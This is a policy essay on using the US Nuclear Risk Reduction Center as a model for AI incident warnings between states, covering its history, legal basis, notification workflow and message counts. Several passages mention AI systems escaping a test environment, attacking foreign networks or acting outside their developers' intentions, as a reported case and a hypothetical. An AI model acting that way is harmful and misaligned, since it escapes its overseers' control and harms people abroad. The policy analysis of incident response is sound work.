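# The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center as a Model for AI Incident Warnings Between States

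## What the centre is and what an AI incident warning would be

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC) is a communications office in the US State Department that exchanges written messages about weapons and military activity with Russia and more than 50 other partners. It has run around the clock since April 1988, under a 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 2021 the department added "National" to the front of the name because the office by then also handled messages about conventional arms, chemical weapons and cyber incidents.

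Interest in the centre as a model for artificial intelligence is recent. In 2026, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, floated the idea of an "AI Risk Reduction Center" modelled on the NRRC (Elmgren and Koh, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, 2026). That September, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Whether the NRRC is a suitable model depends on what the office does day to day and on what a warning about an AI system would have to contain.

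### The office and its traffic

The centre occupies a windowless room on the fifth floor of the State Department's headquarters in Washington. Hammer (2023), in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*, describes a handful of officers on shift, large monitors, two back-up sites, and lines to Moscow by satellite and undersea cable. Diplomats, civil servants and technicians staff the centre, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). The director comes from the State Department and the deputy director from the armed forces. The main line connects to an office in the Russian Defence Ministry.

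Most of the messages are routine. A notification is a written message in an agreed format that one government sends another about a listed kind of event, such as a missile launch, a heavy bomber's flight, the destruction of a launcher or the arrival of an inspection team. The official on shift, called the watch officer, translates each incoming notification into English and forwards it to the agencies that need it. The two sides test the line every two hours, even when there is nothing to report.

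*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) gives figures from the centre's director that add up to about 5,000 notifications sent and received in 2022, across all partners. Roughly two in five fell under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear arms. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and it expired in February 2026. Another third of the notifications came under the Vienna Document, in which European and North American states agreed to tell one another about their forces and exercises. Only a dozen were service or miscellaneous messages. The two sides can also send ad hoc messages that no treaty requires, but they rarely do.

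In 2020, the department's web page *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* listed the centre's counterparts as Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan, the members of the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, and the secretariats of two arms control agreements. China was not among them.

### Hotlines, military telephones and notification centres

Governments keep three different tools for reaching a rival, and the NRRC and the hotline are two of them. The tools differ most in who has to act before a message can be sent.

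A leaders' hotline connects heads of government. Washington and Moscow set up the first in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly diplomatic messages moved. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recalls that the Soviet embassy used to hand its telegrams to a messenger and hope he went straight to the Western Union office. Washington and Beijing have had a hotline since 1998. According to Founders Pledge's *Call me, maybe?*, such lines are meant to help leaders defuse the worst crises and limit or end wars. A hotline is poorly suited to giving a first warning, because the problem must first reach a president or someone close to one, and that person must then decide what to say.

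Military telephone lines connect defence officials. The one between the United States and China, the Defense Telephone Link, dates from 2008. According to Ruhl, US defence officials reportedly used it in 2020 to reassure Chinese commanders who feared a surprise American attack. Setting up a call takes 48 hours' notice, as Elmgren and Koh point out, so the line is better suited to conversations that both sides want to have than to emergencies.

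A notification centre depends on two governments agreeing in advance which events require a message and what the message must contain. Its staff can then send messages without a senior official making a telephone call each time. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call such notifications "in essence preauthorized" and describe the centres as a means of preventing crises rather than managing them. The NRRC was not designed for negotiation, and it cannot restrain a government that means to escalate.

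There is no strong evidence that any of these tools works. Founders Pledge found little empirical support for the effectiveness of hotlines. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the centres have worked, but concede that little public evidence links the centres to the absence of an accidental nuclear clash. One can still observe whether messages arrive and whether they reach the right people quickly.

### What counts as an AI incident

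The term "AI incident" has no settled definition. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists inconsistent definitions as the first problem and late detection as the second. For a warning between states, the most useful starting point is probably the definition Elmgren and Koh adopt, in which an AI incident is a discrete event where the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property in a way that "requires an urgent large-scale response".

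The word "discrete" excludes slow-onset problems, such as a model whose performance gradually degrades. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of escalation rules against ten incidents and variants of them, and concluded that rules written for discrete events miss what they call standing conditions. Their example is OpenAI's own estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because this harm has no start or end date, treating it as a trigger would produce constant warnings, while leaving it out would mean it is never reported. They propose watching for abnormal changes in the rate of such harms, as banks do with fraud losses. That seems a sensible job for regulators but a poor use of an emergency link, so the exclusion looks right here.

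The word "endangers" matters too, because much of the existing law covers incidents only after they cause damage. Gomez and colleagues note that under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI models, the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and that the European Union's AI Act requires harm in nearly all its categories of serious incident. They would escalate three kinds of event immediately, even if no one has been harmed: a model helping someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of a model; and a developer's loss of control over one. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that governments must report even a single case of smallpox. A warning link needs triggers of this sort, because a warning sent only after deaths are confirmed would come too late.

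Loss of control is the hardest term to define. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) uses it for the risk that AI systems become too autonomous and too capable for people to oversee and correct reliably. That describes clearly enough where the technology may be heading, but a watch officer's notification has to report an event. In a notification, loss of control has to mean an AI incident in which a system acts outside its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. The incident might last an hour and end well. IAPS regards a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the first known case of an AI system acting outside its developer's intentions to choose a target and attack it from start to finish.

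Even the narrower meaning is open to dispute, for instance over how soon "promptly" is. Gomez and colleagues tested ten incidents, including one loss-of-control case in which an autonomous agent pursued aims its developer had not intended. That case was graded "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering support, rather than "escalate", the higher grade for events that need international coordination.

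### Four kinds of event a state might report

Elmgren and Koh would keep the channel to risks that both governments share and leave clearly hostile acts by states to other mechanisms. The events on their list fall into roughly four kinds:

- Malfunction or loss of control. The system does something its operators did not want, and the operators are usually best placed to explain it. They may also be slow to admit it.
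- Theft of a model. The thing worth stealing is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run it without the developer's safeguards. When the theft comes to light the harm may lie entirely in the future, and the government giving the warning has to own up to a security failure.
- Misuse by non-state actors. A criminal or terrorist group turns a working model against someone. Here the system may be doing just what its user asked. The developer, the user and the victim could be in three different countries.
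- Cross-border effects of a test. A developer or a government agency tries out what a system can do, and the trial reaches computers abroad. Since somebody schedules a test, a government could in principle give notice beforehand, as it does for a missile launch. Ruhl would extend advance notice to major training runs and to new AI-enabled military systems.

The kinds overlap. A model that breaks out of a test and into a foreign network belongs to both the first and the last. Military systems raise a separate problem. If an American drone swarm lost contact with its operators in the South China Sea, the obvious people to call would be Chinese commanders. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* therefore proposes adapting the existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world.

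### The danger of taking an accident for an attack

Suppose an American company is testing how well a new model can break into computer networks, and the model escapes the closed test environment. Over a weekend it breaks into the control systems of a power company in southern China, and part of the grid fails. The engineers there see a skilled intrusion from American servers, but their logs don't show whether a government ordered it. By now the company may know that its model has escaped, while US officials may not. If China retaliates, the US government will see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack because it ordered nothing.

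Even an accident that does little damage can lead to a serious crisis. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* describes how retaliation in a military crisis can escalate the original incident, and how AI-enabled weapons used in the response could also fail. A message in the first hours could interrupt this escalation by identifying the system, admitting that it is out of control and explaining how to block it. But a government that had attacked deliberately would also have good reason to send such a message.

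Such a warning also takes two steps. The company has to tell its own government, and that government has to tell the other one. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) uses "incident reporting" for a formal notice to a designated public authority, which describes the first step. Elmgren and Koh choose "notification" for the second, partly because "reporting" sounds like a regulatory duty and they want the channel to be voluntary. They also acknowledge that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. Neither government can warn the other about an incident it never hears of.

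### Six questions for any warning link

Much the same questions arise whether the subject is a missile, a cyberattack, a reactor accident or a runaway AI system:

1. What triggers a message? The trigger is the agreed condition that makes an event reportable. A missile launch is easy to recognise. "The system is behaving strangely" calls for judgement, and two governments may judge differently.
2. Who knows first? A government knows about its own missile tests because it orders them. With AI the first to know may be a company's security team, or the victim. Gomez and colleagues warn that for some risks no single actor can see both the cause and the resulting harm.
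3. Who may send it? An officer with standing authority can act at three in the morning. Every further approval adds delay, and another person who might prefer to keep quiet.
4. What does the message contain? A fixed format speeds up translation and limits how much the sender gives away. In an AI incident the details most useful to the receiver, such as how the system got in, may be the ones the sender most wants to protect.
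5. How fast does it go? Transmission is only part of this. Gottemoeller and Zhukov ask whether someone picks up the message, whether that person passes it to the responsible agencies, and whether all this happens quickly. The clock that matters runs from the event to the person who can do something about it.
6. Can the receiver believe it? A secure link gives good grounds for thinking that a message came from the other government, which is different from showing that the message is true. In arms control the receiver has had other ways to check: Gottemoeller told Hammer that the United States does not rely on notifications alone to understand Russia's nuclear forces. It is much less clear what Beijing could use to check an American assurance that an intrusion was an accident.

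## The 1987 agreement and what it allows the centres to send

In 1982 two US senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican John Warner, called for "crisis control centers" in Washington and Moscow. According to the State Department, these would have exchanged information on missile launches, nuclear accidents and incidents at sea, and given the two governments a reliable channel in a crisis. The agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987 was narrower, setting up a written message link for a short list of notifications. A clause also lets either side send other messages if it wishes, and that clause is the best legal basis for an AI warning to Moscow today.

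### From crisis centre to message link

Nunn and Warner's working group on nuclear risk published an interim report in 1983. Gottemoeller and Zhukov recount that the group wanted centres that would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident. The centres would also keep the two sides in close contact during an act of nuclear terrorism and give them a place to discuss their nuclear doctrines and forces. All these exchanges would be voluntary.

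Events that autumn made the idea look more urgent. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, and on 26 September the Soviet early warning system mistakenly detected five American missiles. In November, Soviet officials misread a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, as a sign that the United States might be ready to launch a nuclear strike. The following year Nunn and Warner sponsored Senate Resolution 329, which urged President Reagan to negotiate with the Soviet Union on setting up the centres.

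Blechman and Krepon (1986), two members of the working group, described the broad version in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. They wanted the foreign and defence ministers to meet every year and set the centres' agenda. Each centre would train teams from several agencies to handle crises and would admit liaison officers from the other side's embassy under escort. In time the two staffs would plan together for nuclear terrorism. If someone destroyed a civilian reactor, experts could trade technical details through the centres while their leaders used the hotline. An AI incident would call for a similar exchange. But Blechman and Krepon did not want the centres to settle disputes, and they proposed starting with "clearinghouse" work, the routine exchange of information.

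The diplomacy was fairly quick. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed at their Geneva summit in November 1985 to have experts explore the idea. The experts met twice in 1986, and the leaders approved formal negotiations at Reykjavik that October. The US State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* lists three days of formal talks, one in January 1987 and two in May.

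George Shultz, the US secretary of state, and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, signed the agreement at the White House on 15 September 1987. In remarks published by the Reagan Library (1987), Reagan called it the first new direct channel between the capitals since the 1963 hotline. The centres exchanged their first message on 22 March 1988 and began formal operations on 1 April. The US centre sent its first treaty notification five days later, and the first Soviet notification arrived on 2 June.

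### Why the centres ended up narrower

Gottemoeller and Zhukov report two explanations for the centres' narrow scope. Several American commentators, including Blechman, suspected that the Reagan administration had cut the proposal down to reduce Congress's influence over the negotiations. But according to CIA records of the talks, the American delegation suggested "various roles" for the centres, including notices of military exercises, and the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

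The CIA records are better evidence than the critics' suspicions, but they explain only why the centres did not cover conventional forces, not why they got no crisis teams or dialogue on nuclear doctrine, since both would have been nuclear matters. The records are also one government's account of a negotiation it took part in.

The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord* reported that the two sides had considered staffing each centre with both Americans and Soviets but dropped the idea as impractical because the centres would contain sensitive military communications equipment. A plan to put American and Chinese AI specialists in one room would likely meet the same objection.

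Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the narrow design was an advantage because it let the centres take on new agreements over time. The two governments only had to agree on a messaging service, and they could decide later what else to send through it.

### The agreement and its protocols

The agreement consists of a preamble, seven short articles and two protocols. Its text is public: the United States sent a copy to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, as Friedersdorf (1988), in *Letter dated 8 March 1988 addressed to the President of the Conference on Disarmament*, records. The preamble gives the purpose as reducing the risk of nuclear war, particularly a war that starts through misinterpretation, miscalculation or accident. The articles then provide as follows:

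1. Each government sets up a centre in its own capital and controls it. There is no joint body.
2. The two governments must use the centres for the notifications listed in Protocol I. They can change the list by agreement as they conclude new agreements.
3. They must set up a dedicated fax link between the centres, on the terms in Protocol II.
4. Each government staffs its centre as it thinks appropriate, provided the centre functions normally.
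5. Representatives of the two centres must meet at least once a year to discuss how the centres are working.
6. The agreement leaves each side's obligations under other agreements as they were.
7. The agreement takes effect on signature and has no end date. Either side can leave on 12 months' written notice.

None of these articles requires a round-the-clock watch. The closest provision is a promise in Protocol II to take all possible measures to keep the equipment and the link in continuous operation. Each government decides how many people are on shift and how senior they are.

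The first article of Protocol I lists two kinds of notification for the centres to send, both about ballistic missile launches. One comes from a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war and the other from a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. The 1971 agreement also covers nuclear accidents, but the protocol adopts only its article on launches. So at the start, the centres only had to send messages about events the sender had planned, whereas AI incidents, apart from scheduled tests, are unplanned.

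The protocol's second article leaves the two sides to agree on the scope and format of the information. The third, the good-will clause, lets each side send other communications "at its own discretion as a display of good will" and to build confidence. The fourth makes everything sent over the link confidential unless the two sides agree otherwise.

Protocol II covers the communications equipment. Messages travelled over two satellite circuits, one on the international Intelsat network and the other on the Soviet Statsionar network, each carrying 4,800 bits per second. Both centres had fax machines of the same make and model. Encryption devices combined each message with random data from floppy disks, and each side passed the keys to the other through its embassy. Before sending a fax, operators could coordinate over a typed line called the "orderwire", which had a printer to keep a record.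 Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiver translated. The United States supplied the equipment and the Soviet Union paid for its share. Much of this copied the leaders' hotline, which may be one reason the negotiators needed so few days.

The two governments have since modernised the equipment. In the mid-1990s they replaced the fax function with the transfer of scanned files. In October 2013 John Kerry and Sergei Lavrov, then the US secretary of state and the Russian foreign minister, signed an amendment in Indonesia. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Sign New Hotline Pact*, the amendment mostly concerned technology. It provided for encrypted digital lines, allowed the centres to use commercial channels and removed the language about floppy disks.

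### A treaty or an executive agreement

The 1987 agreement is an executive agreement, which a president can conclude without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. The clearest sign of this is Article 7, under which the agreement took effect on the day Shultz signed it, leaving no time for a Senate vote.

The 2013 amendment was made the same way. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith's *Executive Agreements Database* lists it as entering into force on the day it was signed. The database gives Article II of the US Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, as the legal basis and cites no act of Congress.

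An executive agreement can bind the United States under international law, and most of this one sets out what the parties "shall" do. A president can make or change an executive agreement more easily than a treaty. The 1987 precedent suggests that a signature would be enough to agree to a similar link with Beijing for AI incidents. Congress would keep its usual influence through funding and oversight, which the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes as its role in risk reduction measures that do not go to the Senate.

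### Could an AI warning go to Moscow today?

If an American company found that one of its models had escaped and was breaking into Russian networks, the State Department could lawfully use the link to tell Moscow.

The agreement appears to be in force. It has no end date, it does not depend on New START or any other arms treaty, and there is no sign that either side has given the 12 months' notice needed to end it. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that Russian officials had repeated their commitment to notifying the United States of launches and communicating with it in a nuclear crisis.

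The good-will clause appears to have survived too. The 2013 amendment was mostly technical, and ten years later Gottemoeller and Zhukov still described both centres as able to send ad hoc messages.

The clause appears to cover AI incidents, although a Russian lawyer could object that the preamble is about nuclear war and that the Soviet negotiators had insisted on nuclear matters. The clause includes communications "other than" the listed ones and does not specify a subject. The two governments have since used their centres for conventional arms and, from 2013, for cyber incidents. The State Department describes good-will messages as a way to prevent misinterpretation or miscalculation, and a message that said "this intrusion is an accident and we did not order it" would serve that purpose.

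The clause fits a message in the other direction less well. If a Russian model were attacking American hospitals, Washington might want to write to Moscow demanding that it stop the attack. That demand would be hard to call a display of good will. Washington could probably send it anyway, because the clause leaves the decision to the sender, but the drafters plainly had reassuring messages in mind.

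The larger problem is how little the clause provides beyond permission:

- It creates no duty. A government that would rather keep quiet about an escaped model breaks no rule by doing so.
- It comes with no format. The watch officer in Moscow would get free text in English, possibly full of technical terms that neither side has translated before.
- It does not call for a reply, or even an acknowledgement. The sender could not count on learning whether anyone had acted.
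- It does not say who should see the message. It would arrive at the Defence Ministry, and the people who need the warning may run a power company.

The protocol's confidentiality rule may make it easier for a government to admit a mistake, because the other side has promised not to publish the admission. But the protocol does not define "confidential", so if Moscow sent a warning about an American company's model, US officials would have to decide whether they could show it to the company, which might be the only party able to stop the model.

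Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose a special crisis notification, agreed in advance, for a possible network among the five recognised nuclear powers. The system would flag the notification as unusual, and it would prompt urgent communication inside the government that received it. A similar format for AI incidents would fill part of the gap, but Washington and Moscow would need to reach a further, fairly small understanding to add it.

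None of this helps with China, which is not a party to the 1987 agreement.

### How later agreements join the link

Article 2 of the agreement allows the two governments to add to the list of notifications, and in practice they have done so by naming the centres in each new agreement, such as the 1988 agreement on notifying missile launches. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), in force since January of that year, requires each side to give at least 14 days' notice, through the centres, of one major exercise a year that involves heavy bombers. Its negotiators had to decide what to report and when, but they did not need to design a new channel.

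The added messages soon far outnumbered those on the original list. By the end of 1988 the centres had exchanged 1,800 treaty messages, almost all of them under the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which Reagan and Gorbachev had signed after the agreement on the centres. The two countries can also add messages without a formal treaty. In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that the centres would exchange quarterly notices about each country's strategic arms and its plans for reducing them, and the exchange lasted fifteen years.

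The American centre's work on multilateral agreements has little to do with the 1987 agreement with Moscow. The US government already had an office with trained staff and secure lines, so it gave that office this work too. In November 1991 the centre became the node for the communications network of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, the forerunner of the OSCE. In 1997 it took on messages under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that by its tenth anniversary the centre had handled 15,000 notifications in support of nearly 20 agreements.

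An AI arrangement could use either method. The United States and Russia could add AI incidents to the existing list and send notices of them over the existing link. The United States and China would need a new agreement and a new line, though the American end could be in the same room in the State Department.

### The new name and the bill in Congress

The 2021 renaming changed little in law. Gottemoeller and Zhukov trace it to National Security Presidential Memorandum 34, which also reaffirmed the centre's role in reducing risks and communicating with willing partners. Such a memorandum is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and a later president can withdraw it. The 1987 agreement still obliges the United States to have a centre for its dealings with Moscow, but the office's wider work depends largely on executive decisions.

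A bill now before Congress would give the centre a basis in statute. Representatives William Keating, a Democrat, and Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced *H.R. 8086* (2026) on 25 March 2026. It would establish the centre within the State Department, reporting directly to the under secretary for arms control and international security. The centre would have to operate around the clock, translate and pass on messages, advise on new agreements, give foreign governments technical help with their own systems, and set up a protocol for working with other US agencies.

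The bill does not mention AI, but it would still allow for AI warnings, because the centre's main duty would cover notifications required by arms control agreements and by "confidence-building agreements" on any subject. The under secretary could also give the centre other duties. Voluntary warnings would have less legal support, since the main duty covers only notifications that an agreement or arrangement requires.

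The bill's most practical change would require the centre to have at least one linguist on duty at all times who can translate both Mandarin Chinese and Russian and who knows technical arms control. In December 2020 the State Department listed six working languages for the centre's watch officers, and Mandarin was not one of them. Read literally, the bill requires the same person to know both languages. A week has 168 hours, so at 40 hours each the department would need at least five such linguists, and the bill provides no money to hire them.

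In early November, PolicySoup's legislation-tracking page *H.R. 8086 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) showed the bill still with the House Foreign Affairs Committee, with no hearings, reports or amendments. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

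## How a missile launch notification is sent and received

Before the United States test-fires an intercontinental ballistic missile, it tells Russia the launch date and where the missile will take off and come down. Russia does the same for its own tests. The 1988 agreement that requires these notices is public, and so are many of the rules that the US Air Force and the State Department follow in preparing them, so one can trace a notice most of the way from the missile base to Moscow.

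### What the notice has to contain

By 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union already had rules about announcing launches, but the rules had gaps. As the US State Department explains, the 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war covered only missiles that would fly beyond the launching country's territory towards the other country. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea covered launches into international waters, but required only the ordinary warnings that keep ships and aircraft out of a dangerous area, and these need not mention a missile.

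In 1982, President Reagan proposed advance notice of every long-range missile launch, and negotiators wrote it into the draft of START, the strategic nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. In May 1988, with that treaty still unfinished, the United States suggested a separate agreement on the notices. Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement in Moscow on 31 May, and it took effect the same day. Because the agreement is separate from START and has no end date, it did not lapse when START expired in 2009 or when New START expired in 2026.

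The trigger is any launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile or a submarine-launched ballistic missile. At least 24 hours beforehand, the sender must give three facts through the centres:

- The planned date. The notice stays valid for four days, counting from that date. If the sender postpones the launch within the four days, or cancels it, no further message is necessary.
- The launch area. For a launch from land, the sender names the area. For a launch from a submarine, it need only name a sea or bay, or one quarter of an ocean.
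- The impact area. The sender gives coordinates, either for the corners of the area or for the centre of a circle with a stated radius. It can make the area as large as it likes.

Suppose the Air Force plans to fire a missile from Vandenberg, its test base in California, on 10 March. The notice would give that date, the launch area and a circle in the Pacific where the warhead should land. If bad weather delayed the launch until 13 March, the United States would not have to send another notice.

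The agreement does not require the notifying state to give the hour of the launch, the type of missile or the reason for the test. Some of this vagueness protects secrets. A navy wants above all to hide where its submarines are, and naming only a quarter of an ocean as the launch area reveals very little about their location. START later required notifications to include the type of missile and technical details about the data the missile would broadcast in flight, but those requirements ended with the treaty.

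### From the missile base to the State Department

The Air Force knows about a test launch long before it has to notify Russia. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs America's land-based nuclear missiles, sets out its planning rules in *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023). Before 1 October each year, its headquarters publishes a forecast of tests over the next five fiscal years. Headquarters also picks the missile for each test launch from a pool. About 115 days before the launch, its testing branch sends preliminary planning data to the unit that runs the test range.

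Between 5 and 14 days before the launch, a readiness board reviews the safety risks, the staffing and any unfinished work. Each member recommends "go" or "no-go", and the chair decides. By then, the facts Russia needs are settled, and there are days left to send them.

The notice then passes through several offices. The U.S. Air Force's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Treaties Involving Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2019) describes the route for notifications under New START:

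1. At the base, a treaty compliance officer makes sure the notification is accurate and on time, and releases it into a dedicated computer system.
2. Global Strike Command checks it again and adds any reference information it needs. If the notification fails the system's automated checks, the command has to contact the next office before sending it on.
3. The Air Force Central Node, an office at a base in Virginia that manages this reporting, releases the notification on behalf of the whole service.
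4. The Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the armed forces, forwards it to the State Department.
5. The NRRC sends it to Moscow.

These steps are for New START, but a launch notice probably follows much the same path because it starts with the same command and leaves through the same centre. A notice about a submarine's missile would start with the Navy instead.

Air Force rules require every major command to keep a point of contact available around the clock. New staff may not process real notifications unsupervised until they have finished a formal course, and the Central Node keeps statistics on errors. All these people check whether the notification is correct, without having to decide whether telling Russia is a good idea.

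### Inside the watch centre

The fullest public description of the watch comes from the U.S. Department of State and dates from about 2012. The centre then worked in three eight-hour shifts a day. At least one Russian-qualified watch officer had to be on duty at all times, because most foreign-language notifications came in Russian and many were urgent. The department called this language cover a treaty requirement, although the 1987 agreement contains no such clause. Watch officers handled the messages, and communications specialists ran the terminals that connected the centre to its foreign counterparts.

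The centre had written procedures for sending and receiving notifications. Its support staff kept the manuals up to date in consultation with other US agencies, so that officers on every shift would follow the same steps.

An outgoing notice reaches the centre as a draft, usually electronically. The watch officer proofreads it and checks that it uses the right format and satisfies the treaty. Other staff also review it. The centre then sends it within the time window set by the drafting agency or the treaty.

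The partners agree on a layout and standard wording for each piece of information that a treaty requires, so the drafter fills in the blanks and the reader knows where to look for the date or the coordinates. Standard wording also makes translation easier, and by 2012 software could translate some notifications automatically. TIME reported that in 2023 the centre was testing machine translation more widely, in case it needed more languages than it could staff around the clock.

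Public accounts of the centre give little detail on its size or cost, and the 2012 description includes neither a total headcount nor a budget. If the "handful" of officers on shift means four, a rough estimate is that the rota would need at least 17 full-time people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for leave or sickness. This excludes the director, the military deputy and the support staff. A small watch centre is probably inexpensive to run by the standards of a foreign ministry, but the two back-up sites and the secure lines add to the cost.

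### From the link to the reader

The United States always sends its notifications in English, so American launch notices are translated in Moscow. Gottemoeller and Zhukov identify the receiving office as the Treaty Compliance Directorate of the Russian Defence Ministry. Much less is public about what happens next. For the notice to prevent a false alarm, the officers who watch for incoming missiles must receive the date and the two areas before the launch.

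At the American center, the watch officer translates a Russian notice, then sends it through the State Department's message system and other government networks. If several notices arrive together, the officer deals with the most urgent first. Some messages are too urgent for this process, so the officer immediately telephones military and intelligence agencies, over a secure line if necessary, and prepares the electronic version afterwards.

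Because the officer telephones, the speed of a warning does not depend on someone in another building noticing a new message on a screen. The officer also knows whom to call and does not have to work out which agency is responsible for missile warning.

A February 1988 directive from Reagan's government, quoted by the U.S. Department of State, promised a "permanent, rapid, reliable, and private" means of sending notifications. Staff at both ends test the line every two hours. This is the main check that the link is still reliable, and it should reveal any failure within about two hours. The tests add up to almost 4,400 a year, nearly as many as all the notifications the centre handled in 2022. TIME's reporter saw the messages arrive in a mixture of Russian and uneven English.

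### What the centre sends in a year

Gottemoeller and Zhukov published message counts for 2017 to 2022. The table below shows incoming and outgoing notifications combined. A dash marks years after the United States had left a treaty.

| Agreement | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | 2,207 | 2,420 | 2,368 | 2,120 | 1,704 | 2,073 | 12,892 |
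| Vienna Document (forces and exercises in Europe) | 1,643 | 1,784 | 1,918 | 1,124 | 1,276 | 1,597 | 9,342 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | 1,191 | 1,158 | 1,024 | 957 | 925 | 899 | 6,154 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 1,001 | 647 | 1,004 | 578 | – | – | 3,230 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 132 | 131 | 171 | 118 | 113 | 199 | 864 |
| Hague Code of Conduct (missile and space launches) | 46 | 48 | 44 | 131 | 132 | 180 | 581 |
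| Two treaties on underground nuclear explosions | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 96 |
| Service and miscellaneous messages | 10 | 27 | 13 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 76 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | 12 | 6 | 2 | – | – | – | 20 |

The table leaves out the 26 cyber notifications from those six years. Including them, the centre handled about 33,300 messages, or roughly 15 a day. The first four agreements in the table accounted for 95% of the total. New START alone accounted for 39%, so Russia's suspension of it in 2023 cut the traffic sharply.

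The 76 service and miscellaneous messages made up about 0.2% of the total, and many of them must have concerned maintenance. Even if all of them had been ad hoc, they would have averaged about one a month. The routine line tests evidently do not appear in the counts.

With many partners, the centre mostly receives notifications rather than sending them. Over the six years it received 9,151 notifications under the Vienna Document and sent 191, because dozens of countries report to one another, of which the United States is only one. A multilateral arrangement for AI incidents could be similarly lopsided, with a watch officer in Washington spending far more time on other countries' reports than on American ones.

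These figures do not count launch notices under the 1988 agreement separately, but there cannot have been many, since TIME described them in 2023 as occasional. For most of the centre's history, the officers who handled these notices also handled thousands of routine messages a year, which gave them practice with the equipment and with their counterparts. The staff of a link used only for serious AI incidents would have to get that practice from tests and exercises.

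The message counts measure how busy the centre was but not how quickly it worked. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest measuring how long routine messages take to pass from the link to other agencies, which would be a better guide to the centre's usefulness in an emergency.

### Why launch notices work

The 1988 agreement has a good record. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study of launch notices around the world, found no reported disruptions since the agreement took effect. Most compliance information is confidential, so this judgement rests largely on neither side having complained. But the lack of complaints is stronger evidence here than it would be for many agreements, because both countries have early warning systems that would probably have detected any long-range missiles the other fired without notice.

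The notices continue when relations are bad in large part because they were authorized in advance. The two governments decided in 1988 to announce every launch, so sending the notice is a routine part of each test. Nobody has to make the decision again, and an official who dislikes Russia has no obvious opportunity to object.

The sender also controls the launch, so if the computer system goes down or someone spots an error in the coordinates, the Air Force can hold the missile until the notice has gone out. It knows the date well ahead and can describe the launch with three facts that will still be true when the receiver reads them. It also chooses how large to make the impact area, so it gives up little by being honest.

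More ambitious schemes have done worse. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their countries' early warning systems. A second agreement that year called for notices before and after a launch, and also covered shorter-range missiles and space rockets. Alberque and colleagues write that disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and tax delayed the plans until the two governments abandoned them. They conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last longer than broad and intrusive ones.

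The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code from 2002 that asks its members to announce missile and space launches, also had a poor start. Russia began sending notices under it in 2004 but stopped in 2008, partly because the United States was not sending any. The United States began in 2010. Alberque and colleagues say that nobody outside the two governments can now tell how well either complies. Notices under the 1988 agreement continued over the same years without any reported interruption, perhaps partly because that agreement is binding and each side gets notice of all the other's tests in return.

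### What an AI incident lacks

A missile accident in 2022 shows how an event can go without a prompt warning when the agreed formats do not cover it. On 9 March India fired a BrahMos cruise missile by mistake, and it flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace before crashing. Since 2005 the two countries had agreed to give each other at least 72 hours' notice of missile launches, but the agreement covered only planned tests of ballistic missiles. According to Alberque and colleagues, India did not use its hotlines to Pakistan to give a warning and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still maintain that India fired the missile on purpose.

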